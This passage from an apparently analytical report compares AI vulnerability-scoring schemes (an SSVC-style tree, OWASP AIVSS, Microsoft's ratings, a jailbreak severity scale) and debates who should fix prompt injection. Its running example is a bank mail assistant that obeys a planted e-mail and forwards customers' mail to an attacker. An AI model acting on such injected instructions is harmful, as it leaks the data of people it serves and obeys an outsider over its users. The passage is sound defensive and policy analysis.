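The 11 attack types and three exploitation statuses give 33 combinations. Each combination leads to one of eight responses, and each response has a fixed priority, shown here in brackets.

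| Role | Attack type | No exploit | Proof of concept | Active attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Supply chain | Assess risk (low) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) | Immediate action (immediate) |
| Deployer | Model poisoning | Assess risk (low) | Retrain model (high) | Immediate action (immediate) |
| Deployer | Infrastructure compromise | Monitor (low) | Assess risk (low) | Retrain model (high) |
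| Application | Prompt injection | Monitor (low) | Sanitise prompts (medium) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) |
| Application | Tool misuse | Sanitise prompts (medium) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) | Retrain model (high) |
| Application | Privilege escalation | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) | Retrain model (high) | Immediate action (immediate) |
| Application | Memory manipulation | Monitor (low) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) | Retrain model (high) |
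| Application | Alignment bypass | Monitor (low) | Sanitise prompts (medium) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) |
| User | Data extraction | Assess risk (low) | Fine-tune guardrails (medium) | Immediate action (immediate) |
| User | Prompt manipulation | Low trust (medium) | High risk (high) | Immediate action (immediate) |
| User | Output manipulation | Low trust (medium) | High risk (high) | Immediate action (immediate) |

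Suppose the builder of the bank's assistant chooses "application" and then "prompt injection". While nobody knows of an exploit, the builder only monitors the problem. After the researcher publishes the planted e-mail, the builder sanitises prompts. Once criminals start using the e-mail, the builder fine-tunes the guardrails. The documentation does not define these last two steps. Sanitising prompts presumably means removing or neutralising instructions in incoming text, and fine-tuning the guardrails probably means further training for the model or the filters around it.

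The response changes when real attacks begin, but its priority stays at medium. The new response is also likely to take longer than the old one, because fine-tuning requires training examples and tests. Switching off the forwarding tool may be the quickest way to stop the leak, but no response in the tree specifically involves removing a tool or reducing its permissions.

The tree also omits impact. The builder would get the same response whether the assistant could read only the staff handbook or held the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. CERT/CC's supplier tree would separate these cases by technical impact and public safety impact.

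The choice of attack type can affect the priority more than any fact about the attack. An analyst could reasonably describe the leak as prompt injection, as tool misuse (because the assistant misuses its forwarding tool) or, from the user's side, as prompt manipulation. During an active attack, prompt injection gets medium priority, tool misuse gets high and prompt manipulation gets immediate. The documentation does not define the attack types, so two careful analysts could disagree and have no way to settle it.

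The tree has no branch for the model developer. The closest role is "deployer", whose attack types include model poisoning, so the package's developer may have meant an organisation that runs its own model. The bank is a deployer in the ordinary sense, but the deployer's attack types don't include prompt injection, so the tree contains no response to the bank's leak.

Retraining is the response in five of the 33 combinations, three for applications and two for deployers. A builder that rents access to a hosted model usually can only ask the model developer to retrain it. Retraining is an especially odd response to an active compromise of infrastructure, because it would not remove an intruder from the servers.

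CERT/CC allows organisations to create new trees and decision points, so the AI tree does not break SSVC's rules simply by being different. But CERT/CC wants broad agreement within a community before anyone changes the shared decision points. Its own decision points have values that run from lower to higher, whereas attack types have no such order. The AI tree therefore sets the urgency of each attack type separately, and its documentation does not explain those decisions.

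The package's overview page describes a different scheme under the same name. Its decision points are access to the model, data poisoning, impact on the AI system, and whether a conventional exploit also works. The responses are track, monitor, investigate and act. This version leaves out the role and the exploitation status. An organisation that adopted the package would first have to find out which version its software was running. Neither page reports a test on real findings, so the tree is best treated as one developer's proposal.

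### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP announced version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system starts with the flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has. In OWASP's example, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and e-mail them to a competitor.

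An assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column below gives plausible scores for the bank's assistant, assuming it has limited tools, incomplete logs and no memory between sessions.

| Factor | What a score of 1 means | Bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly controls tools and plans | 1 |
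| Context | Uses broad information about its surroundings to make decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves unpredictably, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' systems | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
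| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

The calculation has two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if the flaw is under active attack, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores are medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

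In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change an assistant's goal, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1, which is high. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on a patch. This suggests that the application builder and the deployer should act, because they control those settings.

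The factors for the bank's assistant add up to 5. If we assume a CVSS score of 6.0 for illustration, the AIVSS score would be 7.0 with no known exploit, 7.9 after the public demonstration and 8.0 once attacks begin. All three scores are in the high severity band, so exploitation status does not change the band.

OWASP chose nearly equal multipliers for demonstrations and attacks because it considers the difference negligible for agents. Attackers can write many of these exploits in ordinary language, and AI systems can help turn a description into a working attack. OWASP does not support the 0.97 figure with measurements, but the approach is useful in practice because, if attacks on models are hard to detect, a missing attack report should not lower the score much.

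The system handles unreliable attacks less well. Greater variation in an agent's behaviour raises the score, even though it may also mean that the attack often fails. An assessor can allow for this through CVSS's attack complexity metric, but the formula does not include a success rate.

Small judgements can change the severity band. In the goal-changing example, lowering one factor from 1 to 0.5 reduces the score from 7.1 (high) to 6.7 (medium). If the bank required an employee to approve each outgoing message, the effect on the score would depend on where the assessor recorded that approval. The score would be 7.6 (high) if approval only lowered autonomy to 0, but 6.6 (medium) if it counted only as a partial mitigation.

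OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor for the AIVSS score, but mitigations can take the AIVSS score below it. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is 9.4 and the AIVSS score is 9.9, but strong mitigations would reduce the AIVSS score to 6.6. No flaw with strong mitigations can score above 6.7, so the score depends heavily on whether the assessor accepts the organisation's claims about its defences.

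A flaw with a CVSS score of zero would still score 6.3 on the agent from the goal-changing example. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated critical and three high, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. OWASP chose examples of serious risks and assumed weak mitigations, so the high scores are unsurprising. But an organisation with many capable agents may find most of its flaws in the top two bands.

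OWASP warns users not to average the scores or read much into differences within a band. It calls the 0.67 figure provisional and intends to calibrate it with data from real deployments. Version 0.8 takes account of more than 1,000 public comments on the previous release, but comments cannot show whether the scores predict harm or whether different assessors would agree.

OWASP is also working on an SSVC-style decision tree for agents, to be used alongside the scores. The web tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* already links CVE entries to particular AI systems. It lets users mix CVSS versions, whereas OWASP requires version 4.0 because the metrics in version 3.1 are not directly comparable.

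### Vendors' severity ratings

Microsoft has published criteria for AI flaws since at least 2019, when Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's "bug bar", its guide to rating security bugs. Microsoft (2023) then announced a new classification to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing reports. The main ratings are as follows:

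| Flaw | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or altered input | Attacker takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges, without a click | Critical |
| Prompt injection or altered input | The same, but a user must click | Important |
| Prompt injection or altered input | Attacker only influences the output | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Poisoned model or training data | Affects decisions or content for other users | Critical |
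| Poisoned model or training data | Affects only the attacker | Low |
| Reconstruction of training records | Data is confidential / general / public | Important / moderate / low |
| Theft of a model through its answers | Model is confidential / general / public | Critical / important / low |
| Extraction of another user's input | Input is confidential / not confidential | Important / low |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

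Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but does not give a formula. It counts attacks that infer training data or other hidden information only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence. This partly addresses the problem of success rates, but Microsoft does not say what level is sufficient and sets no similar condition for prompt injection.

Under these criteria, the flaw in the bank's mail assistant is rated critical because the planted e-mail works without a click. It would be rated important if an employee had to approve each message. Unlike the AI/LLM tree, Microsoft's table distinguishes an injection that steals data from one that only produces a strange answer. The table does not cover who should act, which matters less to Microsoft when it controls both the application and the model. The bank's builder could use the ratings but would still have to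 negotiate the repair with the model developer.

Other developers are less open about how they judge severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often with unpublished criteria, and that a finding one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that developers have a reason to play down severity, because successful jailbreaks damage their reputations. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models, and the paper's evidence comes largely from the pair's own dealings with developers, so it does not show how often developers assign misleading grades.

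A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 showed how far apart such judgements can be. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, officials heard within days of its release that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Anthropic called the finding a narrow, potential jailbreak.

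Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon's concerns centred on the model's ability to write proofs of concept, which security teams also use to understand and fix vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work. People who agreed on what the model had produced could therefore still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

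Anthropic responded with a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do.
- **Breadth:** how wide a range of capabilities it adds.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how easily an attacker can put it to harmful use.
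- **Discoverability:** how easily others can find it.

Severity on this scale depends on what attackers can already do by other means. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have given attackers a great advantage, but finding it with a model today would give them no extra advantage because ordinary scanners can detect it. A jailbreak's rating may therefore fall as public tools improve, and developers would need to reassess old findings.

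Anthropic hopes a shared standard will help developers triage new jailbreaks and discuss them with governments. It presents the scale as a basis for discussion and has asked for criticism. Even a well-tested version would be of little use for the mail assistant, because the scale measures how much hacking ability an attacker gains, while the harm in that case comes from the victim's lost data.

### Who holds the information about the mail assistant

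The ratings below use the same assumptions about the bank's assistant throughout.

| Scheme | After a public demonstration | During active attacks | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI/LLM Triage* | Builder: medium. Bank: no response | Builder: medium. Bank: no response | Exploitation status, role, attack type |
| OWASP | High (7.9) | High (8.0) | CVSS score, ten facts about the agent, exploitation status, strength of mitigations |
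| Microsoft | Critical | Critical | Whose data or privileges the attacker gains, whether a user must click, ease of exploitation |

The builder can complete the AI/LLM tree almost alone, because it knows its role and can choose an attack type, but it may need the bank's mail logs and the model host's records of prompts to establish the exploitation status. The builder can also apply Microsoft's criteria fairly easily, since it can test the planted e-mail on a copy of the assistant and see whether the attack needs a click.

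AIVSS requires more cooperation. The builder knows which tools the assistant has, but the bank may have changed their permissions or added an approval step. The model developer may know most about how the model's behaviour varies, and the bank has to show that its mitigations work in practice. OWASP expects agent developers, security staff and business owners to supply these details to an assessor. Within a single company, they might do this in one meeting, but in the bank's case they work for different organisations and may have no duty to share them.

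An outside researcher can provide the text of the e-mail and the number of attempts and successes, but usually cannot see the assistant's permissions or logs. A severity rating in the original report is therefore partly a guess, and the builder should check it against the bank's configuration before deciding how quickly to act.

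## Application builder or model developer: two opposed views

Even when a finding has a severity rating, the bank, the application builder and the model developer may each expect one of the others to deal with it. Some specialists assign most AI findings to the application or the framework that runs the model, because that code can be patched. Others want the model developer to act, because one change to a model can protect every product built on it.

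Both sides can agree that ordinary programming errors should be fixed by whoever maintains the faulty code. They disagree about the behaviour of the model itself, such as its tendency to follow instructions in the e-mail planted in the bank's inbox.

### NVIDIA's case against CVE records for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025) argues that the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that use a model rather than in the model itself. It starts from the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA describes a model as a static file of numbers, called weights, that frameworks load and run. The code that reads this file, manages users' sessions and handles their data is outside the weights.

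According to NVIDIA, most proposals to give a model a CVE record describe one of three problems. The first is a bug in the software around the model, which should have its own CVE record. The second is tampering with weights or training data, which supply-chain security tools can track better. The third is statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or being easily fooled by unusual inputs. NVIDIA does not count this behaviour as a vulnerability and expects application designers to allow for it.

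NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website copies whatever a visitor types in the search box into a SQL query. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL that turns the search into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the first letter of a password is "a". With thousands of these questions, the attacker can extract the data one bit at a time. The database works correctly throughout, and the fault is in the website, which lets visitors write part of the query. In NVIDIA's view, a model under attack is also working as designed, while the application around it fails to control access or detect malicious queries.

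NVIDIA then asks two questions to decide whether a model deserves a CVE record:

1. Did the model break a security guarantee because it failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs?
2. Does the problem affect only this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it, or would a record merely repeat that every model is open to this kind of attack?

NVIDIA says the answer to both questions is almost always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or trick it, whichever company trained it. A model's users can't act on a record that says only this about their model.

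NVIDIA would probably say that the model in the bank's assistant processed the e-mail as language models do, and that the leak occurred because the builder let the model's output trigger a forwarding tool without a check. Similar e-mails may also work on other models. Any CVE record would therefore name the assistant, and its builder would have to fix the flaw.

The answer to NVIDIA's first question depends heavily on the model's "intended" function. A model that obeys instructions in documents has arguably failed if its developer advertised it as trained to ignore them, but it may not have failed if the developer made no such promise. Cattell and colleagues propose extending model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, to state its scope and intent. This would make the question easier to answer, though a developer could also avoid a "yes" by promising very little.

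### How NVIDIA treats each kind of attack

NVIDIA applies this reasoning to five classes of attack:

| Attack | Cause, according to NVIDIA | Remedy, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model or its weights by querying it | Unlimited queries or overly detailed outputs | Access control and output handling in the application or service |
| Recovering training data | Overfitting, and confidence scores that leak information | Differential privacy or query monitoring, at the system level |
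| Adversarial inputs, including jailbreaks | The application fails to detect or limit hostile queries | Controls in the application |
| Malicious code that runs when a model loads | Unsafe file formats and framework flaws | A safe format or another framework; any CVE record belongs to the framework |
| Deliberately poisoned training data | An attacker has implanted a backdoor in the weights | Supply-chain checks, or possibly a CVE record for the model |

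The model developer is often responsible for the first two remedies. Overly detailed outputs include logits, the raw scores from which a model chooses its next word. A developer that also hosts the model decides whether the interface returns logits and how many queries a customer can make. It can therefore be responsible for fixing a flaw that is outside the weights.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result, usually by adding random noise. To protect training data, developers generally apply it while training the model. A builder that rents a finished model can monitor queries but can't add noise to the training. NVIDIA's phrase "system level" doesn't distinguish between measures a builder can take and those that only the model's developer can take.

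NVIDIA's position on malicious model files has good support. Cato Networks (2026), a security company, found two vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code on a machine when it loaded a model file. One framework silently removed a safety check, and in the other case the check did not work. NVIDIA's own NeMo, a framework for building language models, had one of the vulnerabilities, so the company's rule creates work for its own engineers as well as others. Cato Networks also warns against treating models as mere data, because a model file can carry executable code. Patching the framework fixes the vulnerability, but whoever distributes the malicious file should still take it down.

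NVIDIA makes one exception, for poisoning. An attacker who controls some of the training data might, for example, make an image classifier mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. The sabotage is a permanent part of particular weight files, which users can identify and stop using. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE record, but thinks checking where the data and weights came from will often work better.

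The reasons for this exception apply to accidental flaws as well as deliberate ones. Suppose the March version of a model forwards mail whenever a message contains a particular odd string of characters, and the April version does not. Users of the March version would benefit from an identifier whether a saboteur or a careless engineer caused the problem. Under NVIDIA's second question, an accidental flaw in one version of a model could therefore deserve a record too.

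NVIDIA's argument is also about where to put CVE records, a narrower issue than who should do the work. Further training by the model developer may still reduce a behaviour that fails both of NVIDIA's questions.

### The CVE program's draft playbook

The CVE program has been working on its own guidance. Its AI Working Group, made up of AI and vulnerability specialists, began in August 2024 and surveyed its members on when they would assign a CVE identifier. In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that the results were "surprisingly mixed". The minutes, which the program edited from an AI-generated draft, give no figures, but they suggest that even specialists who had volunteered to work on the subject did not share a definition.

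The group then started a playbook for triaging AI-related vulnerabilities and assigning identifiers to them. The CVE Program (2025) planned a review of a first draft for 12 May 2025, but the CVE Board was later told to expect the draft by 7 July. At the CVE Board meeting on 1 October, the group presented a draft for organisations that release AI-enabled products. The draft covers prompt injection as well as deserialisation bugs, which are errors in how a program turns a stored file, such as a model, back into working data.

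The working group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. This agrees with NVIDIA's main conclusion, but "most" allows for exceptions other than deliberate poisoning, and the minutes do not list any. Board members asked for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

In *No CVE, no problem?*, Yonatan Keller of the security company Zafran reports an early conclusion in which the group distinguishes prompt injections that merely evade a detector, which generally should not get a CVE identifier, from those that produce a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. The leak from the bank's mailbox could qualify, but an e-mail that only got past the assistant's filter probably would not. Keller's account is second-hand, and the final playbook may differ.

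It is unclear whether the group has published the playbook or changed its position. The CVE Board (2026) did not discuss the playbook on 7 January, and neither the board's 21 January minutes nor the notes from the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI and vulnerability discovery mention it. Builders and model developers who want an official rule for a difficult case may therefore still have to rely on the program's general definitions.

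### What developers expect builders to secure

NVIDIA trains models and maintains frameworks, and its AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, gives builders specific advice. One of the most serious problems the team keeps finding is that applications run model-written code without isolating it properly. NVIDIA says builders may add code execution so that a model can draw charts, then extend it to calculations, database queries or data analysis. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the model write malicious code, which the application runs on the builder's own server.

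The builder is in a good position to prevent this because it can run the code in an isolated environment with no access to passwords or customer records, or remove the feature. Neither change requires the model developer's help, and both protect against injections that nobody has discovered yet. The model developer could train the model to write malicious code less often, but it can't isolate a server that belongs to another company.

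OpenAI (2025) leaves some of the work to its customers less directly. Its November 2025 policy provides CVE identifiers for important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. OpenAI generally does not reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers, and it accepts reports of jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour through separate channels. A builder that watches only for CVE records will therefore not learn that a hosted model has become easier to manipulate, so it needs to run its own tests after each model update.

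Application builders can sometimes handle prompt injection like any other vulnerability, as a record for the software platform GitLab shows. The record, in a database run by CIRCL, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that outsiders should not be able to read. It lists GitLab as the affected product and gives exact version ranges, so a customer running version 17.7.3 can see that it needs 17.7.4. Customers could not have learned this from an identifier for the underlying model. CISA's assessment in the same record lists no known exploitation and rates the attack as not automatable, with total technical impact.

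Builders also know what their products are for. If an e-mail asks the recipient to send the agenda to a colleague, an AI assistant for a manager may be meant to do so, while one that only summarises mail never should. The model developer sells the same model to both builders, and training it to treat every such request as an attack would make the manager's assistant less useful. Each builder can write a rule for its own product, such as allowing the assistant to send files only to people inside the company.

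Model developers have a commercial interest in this division of labour, since they do not have to pay for safeguards that builders provide. This is a reason to check their claims, but it does not refute them. Isolating model-written code is the builder's job regardless of who proposes it.

### The case for fixing the model

The main argument for making the model developer act is that a change to a shared component can reach many products. If 400 builders use one hosted model and its developer trains it to resist the planted e-mail, every product that moves to the new version gets some protection, including those whose builders never heard of the attack. Otherwise, each builder has to discover the problem and design its own response.

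Cisco, a network company that also sells AI security products, supports early action on similar grounds. It argues that engineers who understand the weaknesses in AI systems can mitigate them before a model is deployed, and save money by preventing downstream effects. This is close to the principle of secure by design, under which manufacturers should make products safe before selling them rather than leave customers to add protection. Cisco does not measure the saving, and a developer training a model cannot see some downstream effects, such as those of a badly chosen tool.

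Another argument is that builders can see and change little of the model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* points out that conventional attacks target code, whereas adversarial attacks on AI target the data and algorithms that determine how a system learns and makes decisions. Palo Alto Networks sells security tools and has an interest in stressing this difference, but it does create a problem for a builder with only an API key. Such a builder can read the model's answers but cannot inspect its training data, so it may be unable to tell whether a strange answer comes from poisoned examples, weak training or its own system prompt. Even if it diagnosed the problem correctly, it could not retrain the model.

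Prompt injection is especially hard to handle from outside the model. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces the entry on prompt injection from MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). According to the entry, language models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot tell which are malicious. Attackers can write them in ordinary language, or use special characters and tags. A builder can block the sentence in the researcher's e-mail, but the next attacker can ask for the same thing in different words.

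The third argument is about resources. A company that trains a leading model is likely to employ security researchers, while a small firm that writes a prompt and connects a mailbox may have no security staff. Such a firm may not understand a report about prompt injection, and if it goes out of business, nobody will maintain its product. The strength of this argument depends on how many builders are like this, and large software companies that build on other firms' models are not.

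In open-source software, the upstream party may be the one least able to act on a security report. At the July 2026 forum, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation described how rising numbers of reports burden upstream maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after code that others build on. According to the CVE Program, participants wanted the organisations that depend on this code to contribute money, expertise and patches. They were discussing ordinary bugs that people find with AI tools, but the comparison is useful for AI models too. A large company with a hosted model is well able to do the work, whereas a small research group that gives its weights away may be in much the same position as a volunteer maintainer.

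Some security researchers also want public records of model flaws. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written by a co-author of the flaw disclosure proposal by Cattell and colleagues, describes that proposal as the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. AI Village tested parts of the process at its second Generative Red Team event, where participants looked for flaws in AI systems, but the author calls the proposal mostly untested.

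A record for the model could help builders learn of a flaw they share. In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a pilot that would let downstream suppliers publish whether an upstream vulnerability affects their products. If a flaw in a model had an identifier, the bank's builder could attach a statement that its assistant was affected, and another builder could state that its own product was safe because it had no forwarding tool. Neither could do this if only applications can have records. NVIDIA could fairly reply that an entry for a weakness common to all models would be useless, but many flaws affect some models or versions much more than others.

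### Where the SQL comparison breaks down

The comparison with SQL injection is NVIDIA's most persuasive argument. The best reply is that, although application programmers have to use the main defence themselves, the makers of the database had to provide it first. That defence is the parameterised query, which prevents most SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text only as something to look up, even if it contains SQL.

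Language models don't separate instructions from data as dependably as databases can. The bank's application builder can mark the e-mail as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it, but the model receives both the warning and the e-mail as text and may still follow the e-mail's instructions. If application builders are to carry the same responsibility as database programmers, model developers should arguably give them a comparable tool.

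NVIDIA's side can reasonably reply that a careful programmer also limits what the website's database account may do, so that a successful injection cannot delete every record. The builder of the bank's assistant can do the same by removing the forwarding tool or restricting its recipients. The model may still obey the planted e-mail, but it can no longer send the messages to a stranger. No training method is certain to stop every injection, so a builder that leaves a powerful tool unprotected while waiting for a better model puts its customers' data at risk.

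Leaving the fix to the application builder works best when the product does not need the dangerous feature. A mail assistant built to reply to strangers has to read untrusted text and send messages outside the company. Its builder can reduce the damage, for example by limiting which past messages the assistant can open, but some exposure remains unless the model gets better at recognising hostile instructions.

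### The two factual questions behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability and who can fix it. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) define a supplier as an entity that develops, maintains or provides a product, and describe it as typically responsible for investigating reports and able to develop fixes or mitigations. A company that sells access to a model and a company that sells a mail assistant both fit this description, so the program's general terms do not determine whether the model developer or the application builder should act.

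Whether something counts as a vulnerability depends partly on definition and partly on facts that people can check: what the developer promised about the model, whether the behaviour is frequent enough to be more than an occasional error, and whether it is specific to one version. Cattell and colleagues make the frequency test a condition for machine learning in general, requiring a reported issue to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Twenty leaks in 1,000 attempts might meet that threshold.

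If a model developer and a builder each treat a leak as the other's design problem, the 72 hours in which people expect a CVE assignment may never begin. In January 2026, the CVE Board clarified that this period starts only after somebody has determined that the issue is a vulnerability. The Board was discussing a dispute in which a vendor had not at first regarded a reported issue as a vulnerability, while another organisation, acting for the researcher, disagreed and eventually published the CVE record. The minutes do not say whether the case involved AI.

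The question of who can fix a flaw is easier to quantify. Suppose each of the 400 products in the earlier example leaks ten messages a month, for a total of 4,000. The table shows what would happen if some builders removed the forwarding tool, if the model developer halved the attack's success rate in every product, or if both happened.

| Who acts | Leaks a month | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4,000 | 0% |
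| A quarter of the builders | 3,000 | 25% |
| The model developer | 2,000 | 50% |
| Three-quarters of the builders | 1,000 | 75% |
| A quarter of the builders and the model developer | 1,500 | 62.5% |

The figures are invented, but they show which facts matter. The model developer's fix is much weaker in any one product, but it achieves more overall than the builders' fixes if few builders respond, and less if most do. The developer's advantage also shrinks if many products keep using an older version of the model or downloaded weights that nobody replaces.

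The calculation favors the model developer by assuming that attackers do not adapt. If the e-mail now works half as often, an attacker can send twice as many and bring losses back to their old level. Sending more e-mails does not help against an assistant that has no forwarding tool. On the other hand, the table leaves out what customers lose when a builder removes a feature they were using.

As with the severity ratings for the mail assistant, no participant can supply all of these facts alone. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Axios in January 2025 that no single entity had all the information needed to manage AI-related risks (*Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, 2025).

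The answers to the two questions can also point to different organisations. The bank and its builder might agree that the fault lies in the model, since its developer had advertised resistance to prompt injection. But retraining the model could take weeks, while the builder could disable the forwarding tool the same afternoon.

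## Dividing responsibility by control, contract and law

Builders and model developers can disagree about which of them should fix a prompt injection. Under a third view, each organisation is responsible for the layer it controls, so a single finding can require several organisations to act. Cloud companies have long divided security work with their customers this way, and several groups have extended the arrangement to AI.

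The law assigns responsibility only partly by control. It often places a duty on whoever sells a product, even if another company made the faulty component. It also separates the duties to fix a flaw, inform others about it, and report it to an authority, which people tend to treat as one.

### From cloud computing to AI

A company that runs software in its own data centre has to secure all of it. In Microsoft's cloud model, some of that work passes to the provider when the company moves to the cloud, and the amount depends on the service:

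- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS):** the provider supplies computers, storage and networks, and the customer installs and runs everything else.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS):** the provider also runs the tools on which the customer builds an application.
- **Software as a service (SaaS):** the provider runs a finished application, and the customer configures it.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides an AI product into platform, application and usage. The platform includes the model and its built-in filters. The application connects the model to data and plugins. Usage covers what people type, the rules they follow and who oversees them.

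According to Microsoft, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, though a provider may offer a control as a setting that the customer can change. Microsoft wants the platform to have a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs, and the application to have one that inspects the content the application adds to a prompt and its exchanges with plugins. Both systems would check the planted e-mail in the bank's inbox, so the model's host and the application builder would each have a chance to stop it.

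The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, has turned the idea into a detailed checklist, the *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). It has separate instructions for model providers, application providers, cloud providers, AI customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which run the platforms that connect models to a company's systems. The current version has 247 control objectives, each with an owner, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). The bank could use the accompanying 320-question form to check the builder's defences before it buys the assistant.

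Prompt injection spans more than one part of the matrix. Bregkou lists it among the threats that the model security controls address, but the control she cites for it, AIS-15, has the prefix of the application security controls. She finds that only 50 of the 247 objectives have a full counterpart in the EU AI Act, while 112 have a partial one and 85 have none. A builder that meets its legal duties may therefore still have many of the objectives left to satisfy.

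### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, tries to prevent disputes by making exactly one organisation accountable for each component of a system. That organisation answers for the result even if others do some of the work. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider.

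CoSAI applies this to a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. It divides the incident among four parties:

- **The model provider** answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- **The platform provider** answers for protections such as keeping different customers' processes apart, which limit the damage.
- **The application developer** answers for checking inputs, for guardrails, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
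- **The deploying organisation** answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and having a plan for incidents.

For the bank's mail assistant, this would mean that the bank, the builder and the model developer could each start work on their own layer immediately, without waiting for anyone to prove a single cause.

The division of responsibility depends on how an organisation obtains its AI. The table below summarises the duties CoSAI describes for three common arrangements. "Customer" means the builder in the first column of duties, whoever runs the weights in the second, and the bank in the third.

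| Task | Model on a hosted platform | Open-weight model on the customer's systems | Ready-made AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and securing the model | Provider supplies the model; customer evaluates and selects it | Customer handles procurement, deployment and safety; the developer's part varies | Provider |
| Running the model | Provider, with basic guardrails; customer decides on fine-tuning | Customer, including guardrails and monitoring | Provider |
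| Building the application | Customer | Customer | Provider; customer configures it and sets business rules |
| Protecting data | Customer governs it; provider supplies encryption and identity systems | Customer | Customer classifies it; provider filters content and encrypts |
| Setting policies and training staff | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Microsoft, which sells ready-made products, recommends starting with them because they leave the customer with the least to secure. But as CoSAI acknowledges, the customer then sees little of the model's behaviour and depends on the provider's safety systems. A bank with a ready-made assistant has fewer duties but also fewer ways to contain a flaw by itself.

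CoSAI does not always keep to its rule of one accountable party. On a hosted platform, it lists responsibility for retrieved documents as "shared", although these documents are a common route for indirect prompt injection. It also makes the application developer and the agent platform provider share accountability for highly autonomous agents. These exceptions are reasonable, since both companies can affect what happens, but they bring back the ambiguity the rule was supposed to remove.

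The framework predicts that clear accountability will end finger-pointing during incidents, but it includes no measurements to support this and dates only from May 2026. For now, its best use may be as an agenda for a meeting between a customer and its suppliers before an incident.

### What a contract can add

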